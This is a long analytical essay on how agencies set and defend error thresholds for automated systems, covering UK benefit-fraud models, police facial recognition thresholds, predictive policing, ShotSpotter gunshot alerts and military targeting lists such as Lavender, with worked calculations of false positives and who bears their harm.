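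In its own fairness analysis, DWP found that the model referred applicants from outside the UK more often than British ones, but that officials rejected the same proportion of referrals from both groups. Honest foreign applicants can still be worse off when precision is equal. If the model refers 4% of foreign applicants and 2% of British ones, and officials reject half of each, it needlessly delays 2% of all foreign applicants but only 1% of British ones. The result for age is worse, because applicants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred even though their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it, but kept it in use. It lacked the data to test for most other kinds of discrimination, including by race.

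Two-thirds of the housing benefit system's high-risk flags fell on legitimate claims. This system also used flags to start reviews, so a false flag did not by itself stop the benefit.

In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad, and asked them for evidence afterwards. The records were incomplete. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, so the records showed them leaving but not coming back. A missing return is weak evidence of emigration because most travellers come home. If 1% of 10,000 travelling families emigrate and the records miss 2% of returns, the system flags 100 families who have left and 198 who have not. HMRC apologised after press reports, and said it would check tax records and give parents time to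 reply before stopping payments.

### The agencies' defence

Agencies can point to large losses from fraud. Britain's National Audit Office suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the first 18 months after applications moved online. The Department for Work and Pensions says its controls had cut annual losses to between zero and £60 million by the 2025 financial year. The model accounts for only a small part of that reduction, most of which the department attributes to other controls.

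Michigan probably paid out about $8.5 billion in fraudulent unemployment benefits over 19 months of the pandemic, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan Likely Overpaid Billions In Unemployment Benefits* (2021). Bridge Michigan reported that an audit found the state's unemployment agency had removed fraud controls to speed up payments. An agency focused only on avoiding another MiDAS scandal could easily become too lax about fraud. But a state can check whether a claimant exists or is using a stolen identity without calling every unexplained mismatch intentional fraud.

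Missed fraud also harms people outside the agency. Taxpayers bear the loss, and identity theft victims may struggle to claim their own benefits. The Detroit Free Press reported that the federal government had funded 97% of the money Michigan lost. An agency in that position bears little of the harm from either kind of error, so its low share of the harm from false positives does not automatically make its threshold too low. Whether it is too low depends on which error brings the agency more blame or lost money. Under new federal rules on food aid, for example, states will have to pay for making wrong payments but not for wrongly refusing aid.

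The agencies' best argument is that a flag may do no more than start a review. Australia's experience supports this, because the same comparison of tax and benefit records led to manual checks before Robodebt and automatic debts afterwards. A system with many false flags can be tolerable if review clears most honest people before any money stops. DWP says "real people always make the final call" and can cite thousands of rejections that followed a review. But Michigan's investigators let many unsupported findings stand, so an agency that relies on this defence should publish how often its reviewers overturn a flag and how long people wait.

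### Why scandals are a biased sample

Journalists and inquiries investigate the systems that seem to have done the most harm. A city that drops a fraud model after a pilot, as Amsterdam did, harms few people, and its decision rarely leads to a public inquiry. Michigan's 93% is therefore almost no evidence about the typical welfare system. The record can also understate harm, because a system whose victims never learn why their payments stopped may never become a scandal.

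Claimants bore most of the harm in all of these cases, at least at first, so the cases also can't show how a similar agency would have acted if it had borne the consequences of its mistakes from the start. Other causes could produce the same record. Michigan and Australia both drew conclusions that their averages could not support, which looks partly like incompetence, and Australian ministers wanted to appear tough on welfare. Because the agencies bore little of the harm, these mistakes may have lasted longer, even if something else caused them.

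Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. An inquiry with thousands of documents will usually find a memo that predicted the problem, and the files of successful programmes probably contain similar warnings that turned out to be wrong. This objection is weaker for Robodebt, where officials concealed legal advice and tribunals had already ruled against averaging, than for Michigan, where the early evidence came from scattered appeals.

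Sampling from a public register of systems would avoid much of this bias. Britain has such a register, with 125 entries by April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. In its entry for the advances model, however, DWP withholds details in 17 fields, saying they could help fraudsters.

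## The record of facial recognition thresholds

Deployers rarely publish their thresholds and even more rarely explain changes to them. British police chiefs raised a facial recognition threshold in September 2024 and lowered it the next month, and journalists have seen documents describing both decisions.

The threshold applies to the face search on the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all UK forces share. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a phone. The software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, including some of people police never charged. It then lists the most similar people, leaving out anyone whose similarity score is below the threshold. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), an overview of tests on the software.

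### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The collection also held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

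The false positive rate here is the share of searches for a person not in the database that returned a match. Each search compares one face with all 180,000 photographs.

| Threshold | Person absent, someone else returned | Person present and found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more people in every 100 searches where the person is present, and adds about three false positives in every 100 where the person is absent. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one additional person per 100 and adds 30 false positives per 100.

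At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Nearly all of the errors for Black subjects involved women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the rate for white subjects probably reflects a single wrong match and its standard error is as large as the rate itself.

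A false positive harms the person in the database who resembles the suspect, and who usually belongs to the same ethnic group and sex. Raising the threshold reduces false positives for every group, but the laboratory found that the remaining ones are divided less evenly between groups. Police can therefore remove the bias only by raising the threshold until false positives almost disappear. At a threshold of 0.90 there were none in the test, but the software found only 87% of the Black subjects who were present, compared with 91% of the white subjects and 98% of the Asian subjects.

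### Raised in September, lowered in October

The laboratory gave the Home Office draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the next month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but said that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

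At 25,000 searches a month, the fall amounts to about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. This figure doesn't measure how many of the lost matches were correct. A wrong candidate counts as a lead until somebody rules it out, so a force that counts leads will see a higher threshold as a loss even if it removes only wrong matches.

In 1,000 searches, the number with a possible match would have fallen from 560 to 140. If one in ten of the 420 lost results included the right person, police lost 42 identifications and avoided 378 results that contained only innocent people, or nine for each identification lost. If half did, police lost 210 identifications and avoided 210 wrong results, and the reversal is much easier to defend.

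In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches, which suggests that most of the lost matches were wrong. But the test photographs were much better than typical CCTV. Suppose that the old threshold was 0.70 and that a third of the suspects were in the database. At the laboratory's rates, 55% of searches would have returned someone, close to the real 56%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have reduced this to 31%, but the real figure fell to 14%. Blurred pictures probably give low scores even to the right person, so the higher threshold may have lost many more correct matches than the test implies. On the other hand, the national database is about 100 times as large as the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find an innocent lookalike. Police could have found out how many of the lost matches were correct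 by following up a few hundred of them.

The police chiefs raised the threshold when they learned of the bias, which suggests that they had lacked information before. They knew just as much about the bias when they reversed the decision in October, so ignorance of it can't explain the reversal, though they may still not have known how many of their leads were wrong. The reversal fits the idea that tolerance for errors depends on who is harmed, since forces noticed the missing leads within weeks, whereas people whom the software wrongly lists rarely find out. However, officers who cared only about victims of crime might also have objected to losing leads, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. A wrong candidate also does little harm if a trained operator dismisses it within a minute.

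When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it reported that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting", but gave no false positive rate for that setting. In the laboratory's table, a hit rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If the setting is 0.75, about one in eight searches for a person who isn't in the database would return somebody else, even with good photographs. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they use.

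Police inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned a possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. If the inspectors counted the same way as the police chiefs, searches now return possible matches more often than before the threshold went up.

Better software could have reduced both kinds of error. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, though it has an interest in saying so. The Home Office chose to buy an algorithm from Idemia instead. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition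 Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm found every person who was present and returned nobody who was not, across a wide range of thresholds. The laboratory used the same good photographs, so the result does not show how well the algorithm handles a blurred face on CCTV.

The Home Office had expected the new algorithm to become operational in 2026. In November of that year, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could start to roll it out "from next year", so the replacement is still not in general use more than two years after the reversal.

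### The police case and later arrests

Police argue that the threshold matters less than the review that follows, because no decision is based on the software's output alone. A trained operator compares the pictures, and an investigating officer then checks the operator's choice and looks for other evidence.

The search also solves crimes. In the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), South Wales Police said that identifying a suspect took about 14 days without the search and typically takes minutes with it. The factsheet describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used facial recognition on the bus's CCTV and arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence. Successes like this strongly support having a face search, but they support a low threshold less, because a correct match from a clear picture might well score above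 the higher threshold too.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from the database search. That is reassuring only if forces recognise such arrests and report them. The count also leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest, and nobody knows how many there were.

Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes a case that followed within months. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton in early 2026 after a facial recognition search matched him to CCTV of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost 10 hours. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Choudhury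 says that the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard, and that the officers who came to interview him said they could see he was the wrong man. Thames Valley Police has apologised for his distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful.

One arrest among hundreds of thousands of searches is weak evidence of how often review fails. But if Choudhury's account is right, an officer looked at two visibly different faces and approved the match, much as the students in Skitka's experiment followed a computer's advice even when their own instruments contradicted it.

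### Live cameras

British police publish far more about live facial recognition, in which a camera scans passers-by and compares each face with a watchlist. When a match score exceeds the threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold, watchlist size and number of alerts each time the London force uses its cameras. In four deployments between 6 and 8 January 2026, with a minimum threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of about 16,800, the cameras saw about 61,000 faces. They gave 33 alerts, which led to 15 arrests, and the force recorded none of the alerts as false, though it lists one as true but unconfirmed. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition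 Register of Deployments* (2026) has 61 alerts over seven deployments at around the same time, again with none recorded as false. (Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.64 here is not a looser setting than 0.80 in the database test.)

Over a longer period, the Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* notes that eight of the 10 involved Black people, but the force called this imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* later reported 12 false alerts in a year, also from more than three million faces, and more than 2,100 arrests to date.

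The London force's ten false alerts in three million faces amount to a rate of about 0.0003%. British Transport Police had about the same rate at London railway stations, where its cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and gave one false alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Those cameras gave no correct alerts, so their precision was zero, whereas the London force's precision is very high by its own count. Neither the rate nor the precision measures how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

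### Why the live setting is stricter

Police forces may set strict thresholds for live cameras because the public can see them in use. Someone who is wrongly stopped knows at once, and can film the stop, complain or sue. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime campaigner whom live cameras in London misidentified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, and he took the force to court. When a database search wrongly matches someone, that person doesn't find out unless an officer visits them.

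A simpler explanation is that a loose setting would produce more alerts than officers could handle. At the 2.7% false positive rate from the database test, the 18,285 faces that passed one camera in Ilford, east London, would have produced about 490 false alerts in six hours, alongside 12 correct ones. The live watchlist is roughly a tenth the size of the test collection, which might reduce the false alerts to about 50, but officers would still stop four innocent people for each person correctly matched. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) says that live systems may limit the number of faces they process so that officers can follow up alerts immediately.

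The two systems also differ in their base rates. Only about one face in 1,850 led to an alert in the January deployments, whereas a picture in a database search shows a suspect, who may well have a custody record. Even a force that bore all the harm of its mistakes would require much stronger evidence from a crowd camera than from a database search, so the contrast between the two systems is poor evidence that visibility makes police more careful.

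Workload doesn't explain the whole difference. At January's pace of about 2,750 faces an hour, 10 false alerts in three million faces means one about every 100 hours of scanning, and officers could handle many more. Public scrutiny may explain the extra strictness, or the software may separate faces so well that a lower threshold would find few additional suspects. Data on how many watchlisted people score just below 0.64 would help decide between these explanations.

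*Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's summary of earlier laboratory testing by the National Physical Laboratory, reports that the live system had settings at which the differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. Police could adopt such a setting while losing few arrests, if the January precision is typical. In the database search, the equivalent change removed three-quarters of the results. Essex Police went further and paused its cameras altogether after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Police officials seem to act on evidence of bias more readily when they lose little by doing so. The model of a self-interested deployer predicts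 this, though a deployer that weighed everyone's interests would also consider what it stood to lose.

### Leads and evidence

Many police forces in Britain and the United States have a policy that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead. An officer may use it to decide whom to investigate, but must find other evidence before making an arrest.

Under such a policy, a false match is not officially a mistake, because the software only suggested a possibility. Any wrongful arrest becomes the fault of the officer who failed to check the match, and the force can discipline that officer without reconsidering the threshold. After the database findings, the Home Office said police had reissued their training and guidance, but the lower threshold stayed in place.

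Thames Valley Police said it had based Choudhury's arrest on the officers' "own visual assessment", made after the facial recognition match. An officer had told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but saw no need to raise it as a lesson for the organisation because senior police were already reviewing the technology.

A lead-only rule can prevent a lot of harm if officers follow it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises a report in which police inspectors found that some British investigators did not know the rule existed. Police in New York ran about 26,000 searches and skipped a supervisor's check in a third of them, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). An unchecked search isn't necessarily wrong, but a force that relies on review to catch errors has little excuse for skipping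 it so often.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The United States has no official count of wrongful arrests that followed a false match. The Washington Post had identified at least eight by January 2025, and two later cases, in New York and Tennessee, bring the total to at least ten. The true number is almost certainly higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used facial recognition, and innocent people who plead guilty aren't counted. Most of the known victims are not white, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the Tennessee case involved a white grandmother, who spent nearly six months in jail.

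In the usual failure, police test a facial recognition match by showing the person's photograph to a witness in a line-up. The New York Times reported in 2025 that this happened to Trevis Williams in New York. The victim picked him out, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described and his phone's location data put him miles from the crime. Police could have checked either fact before arresting him.

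A line-up is weak confirmation of a facial recognition match because the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit. Suppose that a match has an even chance of being right, and that a witness picks out the real culprit 60% of the time. A positive identification raises the chance of guilt to 86% if the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, but only to 60% if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. An officer who treats the line-up as an independent check will be far too confident. Detroit banned arrests based only on a match followed by a line-up when it settled a lawsuit in 2024. Phone records, fingerprints or an alibi are much better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

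### Immigration officers' phones

US immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025 to scan people's faces in the street and look up their identity and immigration status. Their practice seems to have been close to the opposite of a lead-only policy. In October 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard even a birth certificate if the app identified the person as a foreigner. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration and was relaying what officials had told the committee, so the written rules may require more care.

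Illinois and Chicago, which sued over immigration enforcement in January 2026, put the number of field scans at more than 100,000. At that scale, an error rate that seems tiny in a laboratory could affect many people, including citizens in immigration custody, where a wrong match is hard to contest. The same month, 404 Media reported testimony that officers had scanned one woman twice and received two different names. At least one name was wrong, but an officer following the practice Thompson described would have had to treat both as definitive.

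## The record of predictive policing and gunshot detection

Officers can usually tell whether a face match was right once they meet the person it identified. Crime forecasts and gunshot alerts are harder to check, because finding no sign of a crime or gunfire doesn't prove that the software was wrong.

Place-based prediction software marks small areas on a map as likely sites of crime during the next shift, and a false positive is a marked area where no such crime happens. A risk list ranks people by their chance of committing or suffering violence, and a false positive is a listed person who does neither. Gunshot detection uses microphones around a neighbourhood to locate shots, and a false positive is an alert about some other noise, such as a firework. Any of these errors usually burdens the police with a short trip, while the burden of any resulting stop falls on the person stopped.

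### Forecasting places

Plainfield, New Jersey, subscribed to a crime-forecasting program called PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the program's 2018 forecasts for the city with crimes reported in the predicted place during the predicted shift. Fewer than 100 matched, a precision below 0.5%. Precision was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

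The software issued too many forecasts for its precision to be high. It made about 80 a day, but the police never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. Even if each of those 22 had matched a different forecast, over 70% of the day's forecasts would have been wrong. Americans report a little under half of crimes to the police, so counting unreported crimes might roughly double the precision, but only to about 1% at most.

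These errors probably harmed almost nobody, because Plainfield's police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. The subscription cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second, or about 60 cents a forecast if the software kept producing them at the same rate. The department eventually dropped the subscription.

A forecast can be wrong 99% of the time and still be useful if other ways of choosing where to patrol are worse. In a trial in Los Angeles, crime was almost twice as likely in the areas that PredPol's algorithm chose as in those that police analysts chose. Patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from the analysts' choices, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). But *Predictions put into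 practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that the software's developers co-wrote the study of the Los Angeles trial, and that a separate trial of crime forecasts found no fall in property crime. Nobody made a similar comparison in Plainfield, so its officers' guesses might have done better or worse than 0.5%.

Los Angeles police got PredPol free and started using it in 2011. In January 2019 their cars made 24,247 visits to areas the software had marked, and 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute. A car driving past does residents little harm. Longer visits might have led to stops, but the inspector general couldn't tell which stops the forecasts had caused. The records of time spent in marked areas were also unreliable. For one district, one system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and another recorded 901. The department still didn't know whether its patrols were working,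 according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*.

### Listing people

Chicago police began scoring people in 2012. The first version of their Strategic Subject List identified people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list, and Saunders and colleagues followed them for a year. Three of them (0.7%) became homicide victims. The city had 405 homicides in that time, so 402 of the victims were not on the list.

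A precision of 0.7% may be acceptable for predicting murder. It was more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record, and saving three lives would easily justify 423 needless visits. But Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the list reduced violence. If it did not, the benefit of acting on a correct flag (*B* in the earlier formula) was close to zero, and a deployer that counted the harm would not act on any flag, however accurate.

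The department gave its commanders little guidance on what to do with the list, and most told officers to contact the people on it. Listed people were 39% more likely than similar people to have a recorded contact with the police. They were also about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate rests on only nine arrests. Police said they had looked through the list for suspects after shootings.

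Using the list this way may have caught some guilty people, but it also made the list's accuracy harder to measure, because arrests prompted by the list seem to confirm its predictions. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which means 71% were false positives. Some of the improvement over the earlier version may come from such arrests, and some from counting other gun violence as well as homicides.

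By July 2018, 399,412 people had a risk score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not a court had convicted them. It left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019. When the evaluation of version 1 came out, the department said it was already using version 5. That version might have been better, but nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

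In Chicago, the harm from a false positive depended on which programme used the score. The police department described its visits to people at risk as a warning and an offer of social services, and a needless offer of help does little harm. But commanders could also use the scores to select people for tougher prosecution, and someone who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

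The department shut the programme down in November 2019, a month after $3.8 million in federal grants ran out. It had no plan to fund the work on its own and had not obtained the algorithm from the university that built it. The loss of funding probably mattered more than the discouraging evaluation, which had come out three years earlier.

Los Angeles began using a simpler list of "Chronic Offenders" in 2011. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, parole or probation, violent crime, guns and certain police contacts, and each participating district was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. Because the quota was the same for every district, a quiet district would list people who posed much less danger than those on a violent district's list. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found 637 people in the database, 112 of whom had no points,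 apparently because some districts relied on officers' recommendations instead. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

The standard bulletin said that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Police usually defend risk lists this way, by saying that a prediction is not an accusation. But one district's bulletins told officers to stop the person. Even so, the inspector general could link only one complaint and one use of force to the programme, and officers often failed to find the people they were looking for.

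The inspector general did not calculate a false positive rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so. The programme began as a way to arrest violent people and drifted towards deterring them. If a listed person committed no further crime, the list was wrong about them under the first aim but may have worked under the second. The department suspended the list in August 2018, after a public meeting at which civil liberties groups raised concerns and before the inspector general reported. (Similar lists in Pasco County, Florida, and in London led to legal challenges.)

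### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, belongs to a company now called SoundThinking. Its software picks out bangs that could be gunfire and locates them by comparing when the sound reaches different sensors. An employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

In June 2023 New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), ruled out 47 (5%) and found too little evidence to decide on the other 771 (82%), according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. In the other months that the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

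An unconfirmed alert may still be real, because a gunman can miss everyone and pick up the shell casings. The precision in June could therefore have been anywhere from 13%, if all the unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if all were real. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) reports that the company claimed an accuracy of 97% in 2021. A figure that high is easy to reach if unconfirmed alerts count as correct.

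New York's contract scored the company by dividing its alerts by the sum of its alerts and missed shootings, with a target of 90%, so a false alert raised the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90% without detecting another shooting. Police confirmed at most 20% of alerts in any sampled month. At that rate, the system detected about 21 confirmed shootings in Manhattan that February and missed 30. The company owed the city a credit if it missed the target too often, but the contract had no penalty for false alerts.

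Chicago's results were similar. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted 50,176 alerts over 17 months, of which 4,556 led to evidence of a gun crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Officers recorded a stop directly linked to about 2% of alerts. In other stops, they mentioned the general frequency of alerts in the area, so a false alert, such as one set off by a firework, can count against someone who walks down the same street weeks later.

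The inspector general also cites a study in Washington, DC, which found that residents called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. The study relied on ShotSpotter data, so the low rate could mean either that people rarely report gunfire, which would make the sensors very useful, or that many of the alerts were false and there was no gunfire to report.

New York police argue that the alerts save lives by getting officers to victims sooner. The auditors found that officers arrived 98 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Police say the real gain is larger because callers hesitate. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, so the system finds some shootings police would otherwise miss or learn of late. However, a study of 68 large American counties found no significant effect on gun homicides.

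### What kept the contracts alive

Low confirmation rates have rarely ended a ShotSpotter contract. Chicago's police asked to extend theirs in November 2020, nine months before it was due to expire, and the city agreed the next month. The inspector general's figures came out in August 2021. In New York, the auditors advised the police not to renew without a proper evaluation, and the police replied that there was no time for one, although the contract had almost six months left. The comptroller refused to register the renewal in February 2025, but on procedural grounds. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) says the audit played no part in the decision, because the office can consider only whether a contract followed the rules.

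Other cities have renewed their gunshot detection contracts. Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to renew a $2.1 million ShotSpotter contract, despite objections to the cost and the loss of privacy (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Phoenix renewed its contract despite limited evidence that the technology works, according to Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026).

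Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter but may soon buy a replacement. In November 2026, its voters overwhelmingly supported bringing back gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

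The vote counts somewhat against the idea that deployers tolerate these errors only because other people bear them. Residents of neighbourhoods with sensors face the needless stops, but they are also the most likely to need an ambulance after a shooting, and some may think the stops are worth it. A citywide vote can't show whether they do, since many voters live where there would be no sensors. The voters also had no reliable false positive rate to consider.

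### Why nobody counted

Outside reviewers published findings on the Chicago and Los Angeles lists, and on ShotSpotter in Chicago and New York, between four and nine years after police began using each system. Plainfield's results came out five years after the forecasts were made, and only because the company had left the forecasts on an unprotected server. The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of where officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth.

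Without such records, departments can easily mistake luck for accuracy. A Plainfield sergeant praised PredPol on the company's website because a robbery had happened ten feet from a forecast location. With 80 forecasts a day, some will be near a crime by chance, and officers are more likely to remember those than the thousands that aren't.

One reason police don't count false positives may be that other people bear them. New York's department tracked missed shootings every month but never calculated the share of alerts it confirmed, although it had the data. It rejected the auditors' figure partly because detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later, but it doesn't record how often that happens, so the auditors' figure is still the best available estimate of its errors.

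However, the department also failed to track how much of its own officers' time the alerts took. In June 2023, officers spent 427 hours on alerts that they ruled out or could not confirm, about half an hour on each. The police explained that officers already on patrol handle the alerts without overtime, so a false alert never appears as an extra expense. Plainfield's police didn't check their forecasts either, though these went unused and harmed hardly anyone. Departments seem to ignore errors that they are not billed or blamed for, even when nobody else is harmed. Free software and federal grants probably made this worse, because a department that pays little for a system has little reason to find out whether it works.

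Measurement is also difficult, but not difficult enough to explain why years passed without any. Police could hide a random tenth of the forecasts from patrols and count the crimes in those places. They could also search a random sample of unconfirmed gunshot locations more thoroughly. Either test would be cheap compared with the $45.4 million that New York had paid for ShotSpotter by mid-2023.

Errors that affect police officers may get more attention. Saunders and colleagues describe a 2009 study that tried to identify problem officers using a threshold of 0.50, which gives equal weight to flagging a good officer and missing a problem one. Chicago's list fell far short of that standard, even by its developers' figures. But researchers, not a police department, chose the threshold, and being labelled a problem officer may do more harm than a visit offering social services.

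## The record of military targeting

Police who respond to a false gunshot alert usually lose half an hour. A wrong entry on a military target list can kill everyone in a building, and the armed force that made the mistake bears very little of the harm.

Armed forces tolerate harm to civilians in two ways. They accept some chance of a false positive in the usual sense, where a target is not what they think it is. They also accept that some attacks on correctly identified targets will kill bystanders, which more accurate identification would not prevent. Commanders often estimate how many bystanders will die before they approve a strike.

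### From identification to approval

In the American system, analysts propose a person or place as a target and record why it matters. Other staff check the identification, and lawyers and planners check whether the target is lawful and fits the rules for the campaign. Planners then choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it will kill, based on the blast, the building and the time of day. A commander approves or rejects the strike, and analysts assess the damage afterwards. Software can help at most of these steps. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System program to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. An error made at the start can go unnoticed at every later step if each reviewer reads the record and nobody looks again at the place itself.

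The law of war sets three tests. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

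None of these tests sets a numerical threshold. The attacker estimates both the harm and the advantage, and decides how much doubt is too much. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the military had not even properly standardised the terms its officers use for levels of certainty, although a 2022 plan required it to (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026).

### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, is the most detailed public account of the error rates an army tolerates. The officers said a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter for Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about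 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate comes from a random sample of a kind that few police forces or benefit agencies have drawn, but it applies only to the cut-off in use at the time. One officer said the number of names depended on where the army set the cut-off for a Hamas operative, and that lowering it added police officers and civil defence workers.

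The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The Conversation describes another system that alerted the military when a marked man went home, often to his family. Some men had left again by the time the bomb fell, so a strike could kill the family of a correctly identified target and miss him.

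Suppose an army attacks ten junior suspects, one of them wrongly identified, and each strike kills 15 bystanders. The strikes kill nine fighters and 151 civilians in total. With perfect identification, they would kill ten fighters and 150 civilians. At these limits, the software's accuracy hardly affects the civilian toll.

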